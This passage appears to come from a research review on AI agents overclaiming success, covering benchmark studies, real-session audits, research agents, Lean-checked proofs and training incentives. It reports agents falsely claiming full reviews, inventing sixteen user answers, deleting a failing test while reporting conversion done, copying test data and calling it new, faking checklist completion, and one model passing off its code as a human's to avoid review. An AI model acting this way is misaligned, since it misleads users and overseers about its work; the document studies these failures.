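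When the researchers had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, it gave the same answer every time for 91% of the runs. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that its verdicts were correct. The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation, because the researchers made the collections large and deeply nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The 80% figure describes long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to everything agents do.

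### Delegating the reading

Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing the files among subagents would solve the problem. They ran six Claude and GPT models through the same tasks another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that left a file unopened | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
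| Misleading reports, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

With subagents, the reviews were more thorough, and a user was less likely to receive a misleading report. But when a review was still incomplete, the user was less likely to be told, because more reports left out the gaps without claiming a full review. These omissions rose from 20% to 44% of incomplete runs, while false claims of a full review fell from 61% to 50%.

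The main agent may have lacked information about which files its subagents had skipped. The agents also opened 97% of the files on average instead of 87%, and a smaller gap is easier to overlook. The increase was clear only for the Claude models. The GPT models' reports were already misleading in more than nine out of ten incomplete runs without subagents.

### What the false claims hid

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that left a gap in their review and didn't mention it missed 42.0%.

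Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they had not. The 1.8-fold difference reflects partial reading. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it hid the partial reading from the user.

Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of the defects, 76.8%. Many of these runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to find. So an honest report doesn't mean the review was good, but the user can see from it that someone still has to check the rest.

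The agents that truthfully claimed full coverage still missed about a third of the defects. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single proof that contained an error. In some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct, textbook form and certified the proof. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model seems to have recognised a familiar argument and reported on that instead of the text it was given. This resembles premature closure, although the final reports alone aren't enough to establish what happened.

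### Overselling in real sessions

Benchmark tasks can't show how often users meet this behaviour in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 grade about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study.

The judge looked for "overselling", leaving the user with a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports when the agent could easily have given an accurate one. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests removed one that kept failing. It noted the removal in its reasoning but told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick beside it. Because the agent had noted the removal, this comes closer to lying than most of the examples so far.

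Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In 3,627 of its own sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. The often-quoted figure of about 2% for severe overselling applies only to SWE-chat, and the rate across both collections would be about 1%. Transluce doesn't explain the large difference between the collections, which had different users, tasks and models.

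An instance was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about product decisions, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and saved them in a file whose contents other agents would treat as settled. The puzzled user asked where the answers had come from.

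In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't get past the login page to see the link. The agent had written the link and deployed the code, so it had some grounds for the claim, and the user could quickly check the claim.

Transluce designed the severe category to avoid false alarms. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against every severe verdict, and the judge had to treat anything unknown as not severe. Transluce also had difficulty catching agents that misled by omission. The 1.8% figure is therefore probably an underestimate.

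*AgentSWE* used a narrower test, counting only claims of completion that the agent's own records contradicted. It found them in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on improvements to existing ones, or 15% overall.

Despite that fairly low rate, the agents built from scratch scored an average of 11 out of 100 on hidden test cases. Their builders had seen only two example cases, and eleven builds that scored at least 90 on those averaged less than 10 on the hidden ones. A builder that reported passing its examples described its records accurately but delivered an agent that mostly failed. Comparing the report with the transcript wouldn't reveal this failure, because it never appeared in the transcript.

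Some of the delivered agents also overclaimed. In 13 of 33 deliveries that added features to existing products, the new agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One documentation-writing agent declared its run complete although four of the five required kinds of output were empty.

### Why 80% and 2% do not conflict

The two headline figures answer different questions, and most of the distance between them disappears once the counts are set side by side.

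| Study | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim or undisclosed gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim or undisclosed gap | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review | All reviews | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Sampled SWE-chat reports | 37.2% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
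| *AgentSWE* | Claim of completion that the records contradict | Audited reports | 14.8% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | Its own sessions | 5.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The 80% figure excludes runs in which the agent opened every file and so had no gap to hide. Including them lowers the share to 55%, and counting only outright false claims lowers it to 36%. By contrast, dropping the severity requirement raises Transluce's figure for SWE-chat from 1.8% to 35%.

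The two ends are both about a third partly by coincidence, because the tasks and models were so different. Claude Opus 4.6 produced more than three-quarters of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce graded. Smyth and colleagues tested newer models on reviews designed to be demanding, and they did not grade severity. Claiming to have read 240 proofs after opening one might well count as flagrant under Transluce's rules.

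The agreement between Yang and colleagues and Transluce is slightly stronger evidence, because one used human graders and the other used a language model. Both found a problem in roughly a third of what they examined. But both drew on SWE-chat, whose users are early adopters working on public code, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

The rate of overclaiming can be very low on short tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen agent set-ups on small repositories in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. Over twelve runs, most never reported success after taking the shortcut, and two products, Codex and Gemini CLI, did so twice. Twelve runs is a small sample, though, and an agent that overclaimed 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing so in that many runs.

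The same agents differed much more when a user insisted on something the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. An agent's record on one kind of misleading report doesn't reliably predict its record on another.

### How little a report contains

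A report with no false claims can also leave a user badly informed because it is short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, extracted the claims from the last message of each SWE-chat session and matched them with the agent's actions. Across the 5,115 of 5,851 sessions that had the necessary records, the last message referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions.

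Much of this is unavoidable. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims, and few users would want to read about every file an agent opened. Reports were almost as thin when the developer kept the agent's code as when the developer later changed or removed some of it, with a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

We can't tell from the study how many of the claims were false. The researchers used a language model to classify whether the log supported the claims that simple rules couldn't match, then checked 99 of its classifications by hand. The model marked 66 of those 99 claims as supported, and the human coder marked 36. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's result that 35.3% of claims lacked support.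 That figure doesn't count as a third confirmation of the SWE-chat figures above.

The hand-checked claims include some clear errors. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after only searching the test files for text. Another said it had created a pull request when it had only looked at existing records.

The researchers also report that when agents departed from their original plan, their reports resembled the plan more than the work. They scored each report by how much of its sequence of actions matched the plan, minus how much matched the log of the work. This score rose with the distance between plan and log (a correlation of 0.55).

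Part of that result follows from how the score is calculated. If an agent carried out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, and the score can't be positive. Once the agent departs from the plan, even a report written at random can get a positive score. It is plausible that agents describe what they meant to do, but testing this would require a comparison with reports shuffled between sessions.

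Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured whether a reader could answer questions about an agent's work. Counting actions instead would have given a trivial file search the same weight as a failed test. They followed an agent through 37 coding tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about matters such as failed attempts, risks, decisions and progress. A language model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly when it had the full record, but 52.0% when it had only the agent's reports.

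Even for 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, the reader of the reports scored 57% at the end, while the reader of the full record scored 92%. The gap was similar, about 36 points, for questions that two models had both labelled as relevant to a supervisor. In one session, the agent had realised that its change could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then returned on another device, but it never reported this.

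More often, the agent mentioned something without enough detail to be useful. Two human annotators classified 55% and 59% of the missing information this way. For example, in one report the agent mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't explain that there were two test scripts or what each one did.

The agent answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. So a user can recover much of what a report leaves out by asking the agent, but only if something in the report prompts them to ask.

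### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 lists five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. One is the release the model declared healthy while errors accumulated. In another, the model said it had tested work end to end when it had not. In a third, it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security issue. It also once tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

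The claim about end-to-end testing gives false reassurance, while the security finding may be a false alarm. In both cases, the user appears to have a test result that doesn't exist. Finding a weakness counts as success for an agent that is looking for one, so it can overclaim with bad news as easily as with good.

Anthropic also tests whether its models report flawed results uncritically and whether they summarise code honestly. An agent can pass on flawed results without saying anything false about its own work. For example, it could compute an average correctly, report it accurately and never mention that half of the data was missing. Comparing the report with the list of actions would not reveal this fault, so it needs a separate test.

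Developers still acknowledged the problem in later models. As Smyth and colleagues note, Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, according to its system card, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a better record on false claims of completion, which suggests some progress, but that record comes only from simulated sessions.

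## How research agents announce results too soon

A wrong research result usually has no visible symptom, so it is harder to notice than a failed bug fix. If an agent's fix for payment timeouts is wrong, the payments time out again and somebody notices. If an agent wrongly reports that a new training method raises a program's accuracy from 81% to 93%, the mistake can survive until someone tries to repeat the work. The agent also has little reason to keep looking, because it seems to have found the large gain the user asked for.

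### Checking a jump in accuracy

Suppose the program sorts customers' messages by topic, and the agent compares its new training method with the old one, the *baseline*, on 1,000 test messages. The new method may really be better, but at least four other things can produce such a jump, and in this example each accounts for part of it.

| Possible explanation | Check | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
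| None yet (the agent's report) | None yet | 81% | 93% |
| Changed metric | Score both methods' answers with the same program | 81% | 91% |
| Broken baseline | Run the old method with its usual settings | 86% | 91% |
| Leakage | Leave out test messages that also appear in the training data | 86% | 88% |
| Chance | Train each method five times and average the scores | 86% | 87% |

The agent had written a new scoring program that skipped any message the sorter failed to label, which made the new method look two points better. It had also trained the old method for less time than usual. A quarter of the test messages were in the training data it had collected for the new method. This overlap is called *leakage*, and it means the sorter can recall answers instead of working them out.

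The remaining gain is one point, which is too small to trust if single training runs differ by several points. Repeating the original test would have given about 93% again, so it would not have revealed any of the first three problems.

In the checkout example, one fault caused the timeouts. Here, even a sceptical reviewer who found the scoring error might think it explained the whole jump and stop looking, with ten of the twelve points still unexamined.

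An agent is more likely to mistake luck for a real improvement when it tries many ideas and reports the best. If each of 20 useless methods has a 5% chance of looking significantly better than the baseline, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Luck can also have a large effect on the score of a single run. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, 2026) ran agents on scientific tasks five times in each of several hundred set-ups. Among genuine attempts, 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same set-up, and the other 46% was between set-ups. Reliably comparing two set-ups took about five runs of each.

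### Four attempts at autonomous research

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to get from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper with little human help, and three of the attempts failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro developed the ideas, planned the experiments and evaluated the results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did most of the coding and drafted the paper.

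The first was about teaching programs to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. In two runs, the model wrote a stripped-down prototype instead of the planned method. It also kept going back to an outdated version of the game software because it attributed unrelated program failures to the correct version, much as the debugging agents kept returning to their first hypothesis.

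In the second attempt, the agent had to combine a planning method called tree search with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method and wrote that this preserved the project's "core" idea. In any case, the experiment could not have shown whether the new method beat the baseline, because both avoided nearly every accident in the test, a simple game about crossing a frozen lake.

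In this case, the agent that evaluated the results correctly objected that the method's name no longer matched what the program did and that the experiment had not meaningfully tested the hypothesis.

The third attempt concerned programs that learn to predict their surroundings. The plan assumed a fixed set of recordings, but Dreamer, the baseline, has to learn by acting. When its version of Dreamer hit an error, the agent kept simplifying the work instead of looking for the cause.

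The fourth attempt produced a paper on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The paper's main finding was that a plausible detection method did not work well. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one. Even in this attempt, the agents did not flag some plainly broken output until a person stepped in.

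Across the attempts, the agents consistently reported success despite clear failures. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluating agent relying on report files written during the experiments rather than on the raw logs, so one optimistic summary became the evidence for the next. Claude Code also described the work in its drafts as "the first ever paper" on a subject or a "seminal" contribution, whatever the results were. The researchers toned down such claims when they edited the paper with Claude Code.

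The agents also went ahead with a comparison when the baseline was performing 95% below its established level. Almost any new method would look like a breakthrough next to a baseline that weak.

Trehan and Chopra's account is good evidence of how false success can pass from one stage of a project to the next, but it can't show how often that happens. They tried only four ideas, with models from 2025, and did not count how often each failure occurred. People also ended most of the failed experiments themselves.

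*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) later tested stronger agents against a harder standard. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

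The result comes from a sample of only two papers, and it measures what the agents achieved, not how honestly they described it. It does show why a report that every experiment ran successfully may be true and still give the user very little information. An agent can write programs that run without crashing and still learn nothing about the research question.

### Predicted scores and actual scores

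Wiedmann and colleagues also compared agents' expected scores with their actual scores. Each agent had to find a published specialist model and work out how to use it. The tasks included estimating the redshift of galaxies (how much their light has stretched, which indicates distance) from images, predicting how RNA molecules fold, and recognising stretches of DNA that switch genes on. In half of the set-ups, the agent had to state the score it expected.

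The researchers calculated

calibration error = (predicted score − actual score) / |R − B|

where *R* is the specialist's score and *B* is the score of the language model answering without tools. On the RNA task, *R* was 0.735 and *B* was 0. An agent that predicted 0.70 and got 0.60 would have an error of 0.10 / 0.735, or about 0.14. A positive error means that the agent expected too much. Unlike the calibration measures for software repairs, this one compares two scores, not a probability with a success rate.

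On average, the agents were overconfident. The average error across the three tasks was 0.093 for Qwen-122B and 0.092 for the larger Qwen-397B. It was −0.016 for Claude Sonnet 5, which slightly underestimated its results on average. Its individual predictions may still have been inaccurate, since overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average.

A small average error can also hide large mistakes. On the galaxy task, the language model alone scored −2.70 and the specialist 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The error is divided by the gap between those two scores, so an agent could predict a useful 0.5, get a worthless −0.5 and still have an error of only 0.29.

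Giving agents more information about the task reduced the error. The researchers gave some agents only the task, and gave others the task plus the name of the specialist to use, instructions for loading and running it, or a full recipe. The recipe had the strongest effect by far, sharply reducing both the average error and its spread.

The recipe also made the work succeed. On the galaxy task, average scores without it ranged from −0.71 to −0.38, while every completed run with it matched the specialist's score of 0.753. An agent that always expected to match the specialist would therefore look overconfident without the recipe and well calibrated with it, even if its judgement had not changed. Good instructions make an agent's predictions more reliable, but they may not make the agent better at noticing that its work has failed.

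Telling agents to verify their answers did little. Most checked only that the answer had the right format. The share that checked against reference data rose from 19% with no instruction to 22% when they were told not to submit without convincing evidence. A tool that scored the agent's current answer on request worked much better, cutting Qwen-122B's error from 0.093 to 0.002. But the tool compared the answer with the correct solution, which isn't available for an open research question.

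An accurate score also does not guarantee a good search. The fourth task was 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. The specialist answered 67% correctly, and the language model would have answered 97% correctly on its own. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of the main runs and averaged 69%.

With the scoring tool, Qwen-122B predicted its accuracy on these questions almost perfectly, but that accuracy rose only from 71% to 73%. This is premature closure without overconfidence, because the model measured a mediocre result correctly but evidently seldom tried the obvious alternative of answering the questions itself.

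### Measuring apparent success

One way to detect a false gain is to score the same work twice, once with the measure the user would normally check and once with a measure that is harder to game. The difference between the scores shows how much of the success is only apparent. This comparison is relevant to what the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls *apparent-success-seeking*, a learned tendency to look successful, possibly at the expense of actually succeeding.

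In 2026, a developer tried part of this idea on an ordinary task. The developer showed four models a spam filter's instructions and its test messages, and asked for about ten new and varied examples to add to the instructions. Copying the test messages would be another case of leakage, because it would raise the filter's score without making it better at recognising other spam.

Each model had 20 tries. Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied any, although some of Sonnet's examples closely followed the pattern of the test messages. Only two of the 26 replies with copied messages mentioned the copying. When the developer then pointed out the overlap and asked for new examples, the model copied test messages again in five of the 26 cases. In one of these, it described its examples as "10 genuinely new, diverse" ones.

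The developer counted copied messages but did not measure how much they inflated the filter's score. That would take a second set of messages that the models had never seen. If the filter scored 95% on the visible set and 78% on the hidden one, the gap would be 17 points, and a set of examples without copied messages would show how much of that gap was due to copying. The experiment covered one task, and the models replied to messages instead of working as agents, so the rates are weak evidence about longer research projects. The task did have a hidden answer that the developer could check, which many research questions lack.

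### What a proof checker changes

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes settle whether a result is correct. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is proved as stated, regardless of how the model found the proof or how confident it was. Unlike an experimental result, the proof can't be wrong because of a broken baseline or a lucky test set.

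AI systems have proved major open results in this way. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on ten open problems, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each argument. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, with or without formal checking.

Someone still has to check a proof that hasn't been formally verified. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that it is hard to establish whether those attempts are correct without expert review.

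On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A complete Lean proof could not have contained the error, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI warned in its notes on the release that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

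Three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code were withdrawn, but that figure includes only errors that came to light within a day, so it is not an error rate.

The release also included the number of problems OpenAI had given the model, about 4,000 (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so OpenAI published results on roughly 9% of them. After the earlier release of ten results, Willison (2026), who writes about AI tools, had pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success.

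To judge an experimental result, readers need to know the number of attempts, because the best of 20 useless methods can easily look good by luck. In mathematics, 3,600 failures would not weaken a checked proof, but readers still need the number of attempts to judge how capable the model is.

A checked proof can also establish less than a reader assumes. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version but would not flag the statement itself. In other cases, a mistake in the statement could produce a theorem that is true and easy to prove but is not the one the author meant.

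Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a narrower corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

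Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the blog's author to look at the code, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

With a proof checker, a mathematician can therefore concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the intended one, instead of following every step of the argument. This takes a minute for Fermat's theorem. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, the definitions behind the statement fill about 5,600 lines. Xena reports that nobody had yet worked through these questions systematically for many of OpenAI's manuscripts, but reports no reason to expect the results to fail.

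### Correct but already known

Lean can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had instead found existing papers containing the solutions. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged the mistake.

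The people announcing the results misunderstood the word "open", taking it to mean that no solution existed. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that he meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding papers that Bloom had missed was useful work, but it was not the same as proving the theorems.

People made the false claim, so it is not evidence that GPT-5 overclaimed. If the model had answered a question by pointing to a paper with the solution, its report was accurate and people exaggerated it afterwards. In Trehan and Chopra's project, by contrast, Claude Code wrote that the work was the first of its kind, and people corrected the claim. Judging whether a model exaggerates requires reading what it wrote, because an announcement may be bolder or more careful than the model's output.

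## How training can reward overclaiming

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes behaviour that received a high score, or *reward*, more likely, including behaviour that nobody meant to encourage.

If graders give higher scores to reports such as "found and fixed the root cause", agents may learn to write them whether or not they are true. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, with support ranging from a mathematical proof to one researcher's experience working with agents.

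### Scoring that gives no credit for doubt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. The student should always guess, because a guess might earn a point.

Suppose a debugging agent thinks there is a 40% chance that memory exhaustion caused the timeouts. Under the exam's rules, naming memory as the cause has an expected score of 0.4, while "I don't know" scores 0. Naming memory would still have the higher expected score if the agent's confidence were only 5%.

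A penalty for errors changes this. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is correct and *k* the number of points an error costs. The expected score of making the claim is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *k* = *p*(1 + *k*) − *k*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3, the agent should make the claim only if it is more than 75% confident. This is the same formula as the earlier threshold for acting on a diagnosis, *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is now the penalty for a false claim and *M* is the point missed by staying silent.

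| Chance that the claim is right | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If wrong claims carry no penalty, any claim that might be right has a positive expected score. Even an agent that is 80% sure would score better on average by saying that it doesn't know if the penalty were 9.

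Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the question itself, along with the penalty for a wrong answer. They suggest thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. By their own formula, the penalty for 75% should be 3, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. When it is hidden, larger penalties favor more cautious models.

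Kalai and colleagues' central result is a proof that declining to answer never has the highest expected score under all-or-nothing grading, whatever a model believes about the possible answers. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used such grading. One was SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks in which a patch either passes the tests or fails. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but even there an answer that admits ignorance may score lower than one with invented facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

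### Objections to the exam argument

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess always beats a blank on a multiple-choice test, but that guessing on open-ended tasks helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, while a blind guess at a twenty-line repair is almost never right. This limit rarely matters in debugging, because an agent nearly always has a log entry or an error message on which to base a guess.

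A wrong answer may also have nothing to do with incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing knowledge and a reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them in an experiment. It tries to separate them by comparing questions about real but obscure facts with questions that have no answer. A model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs, so missing knowledge can't easily explain a difference in the model's responses.

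Penalties for wrong answers can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose an agent early in its training gets only 10% of its diagnoses right. With a penalty of 3, each claim has an expected score of −2.6, so the agent soon learns to answer "I don't know" every time. Reinforcement learning works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so once every attempt scores 0, the agent has nothing left to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for this kind of collapse. Until developers have a reliable one, they have a reason to keep grading without penalties.

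The proof is about test scores, and a developer doesn't have to train a model on the tests it later reports. Benchmarks can still influence the model indirectly if the developer uses them to choose which version to release. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) provides some direct evidence from training. It reports that reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards often makes models less well calibrated and more likely to give wrong answers on other kinds of problems. To address this, the paper adds a reward for accurate confidence, much as Hathidara did with the household agent.

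SWE-bench grades a patch by running tests on it, and the agent's final report doesn't affect the score. An agent can submit its best patch, write "I am 40% sure this works", and get the same score as if it had written "verified". All-or-nothing grading therefore rewards submitting a doubtful patch, but it neither rewards nor penalizes a report that hides the doubt. Training can reward overclaiming itself only if the report is also graded.

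### Graders that see only part of the work

Many tasks have no test suite, so developers ask people to compare answers and then train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model can pick up those people's tastes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, reports that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that using a language model as the judge can make this bias worse.

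In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that reward models tended to favour answers with high stated confidence, regardless of how good the answers were. Suppose a grader can't check a diagnosis and gives 0.7 to "the cause is probably memory" and 0.8 to "the cause is memory". Dropping "probably" then earns an extra 0.1, whether or not memory was the cause.

A grader that doesn't favour confident reports can still reward a misleading one if it sees only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, also from 2024, Lang and colleagues analysed this case mathematically, assuming that human evaluators score what they believe happened based on incomplete observations. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on those scores leads an agent to make its work look better than it was, to spend effort on impressing the evaluator, or both.

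An example with invented numbers shows the first effect. An agent's repairs pass a load test 60% of the time. The evaluator sees only the log, and gives 1 for a passed test, 0 for a failed one and 0.8 if the log is clean but shows no test. An agent that always logs the result averages 0.6, while one that leaves out failed results averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Training would favour the second agent, although both produce equally good repairs.

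The incentive depends on what the evaluator assumes. An evaluator who treats a missing test as a failed one gives 0 in both cases, so hiding the result earns nothing. A grader with a partial view can therefore avoid rewarding concealment, but the proof implies that the grader has to know what should be in the record. This is difficult when the agent decides what goes into its own report. In Xu and colleagues' study, a reader who had only the agent's reports could answer barely half of the questions about the work.

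Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another 2024 paper. They trained models with a standard method based on human preferences, then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

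Without being trained to mislead, these models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests their evaluators thought of. The size of the effect may not carry over to current agents, because the models are now old and the evaluators were in a hurry, but training can reward the same behavior whenever a grader runs out of time before finding the error.

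Smyth and colleagues cite 2026 work by Højmark and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward. In some cases this meant favouring task completion over honesty.

### Tasks that are hard to check

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026) applies the same idea to long agent sessions in its account of apparent-success-seeking. Greenblatt drew mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In his experience, the agents oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This was most common on large, difficult tasks that a program could not easily grade.

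In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on one task while another waits, and to make it interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said that it had not.

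Another agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. Greenblatt discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. An agent also built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but each question gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a tidy sample without comment. It named the flaw immediately once he asked whether there were any issues.

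He tried to stop agents from quitting early by giving them an exit checklist. To finish, they had to write a set sentence declaring the checklist complete. Agents sometimes wrote the sentence without completing the checklist. When a reviewing agent told them something was missing, they cited time constraints that did not exist or called the missing part future work.

Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a bad job, though he had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie.

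He starts from the observation that the agents tended to skip the harder parts, where they were likely to fail and where a program could not easily check whether they had done the work. If an agent tries such a step and fails, the grader can see the failure and mark it down, but an agent that skips the step without saying so may lose nothing. If graders in training can't detect the omission, reinforcement learning will favour it.

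This is a conjecture. Greenblatt was describing his own experience and could not see how the models were trained. He points out that he uses agents in unusual ways, often running them unsupervised for a long time, which probably makes the behaviour more common. He also says that in many of his examples it is unclear whether the agent was misleading or just not capable enough. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found more cheating on its hardest tasks, which gives some outside support for the link with difficulty.

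By "apparent-success-seeking", Greenblatt means a loose collection of habits and motives that did well in training, many of which he compares to "subconscious" drives. He does not think the agents are following a plan to deceive. The term describes outward behaviour and leaves open what happens inside the model.

He also estimated about a 70% chance that over the following year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about the answer.

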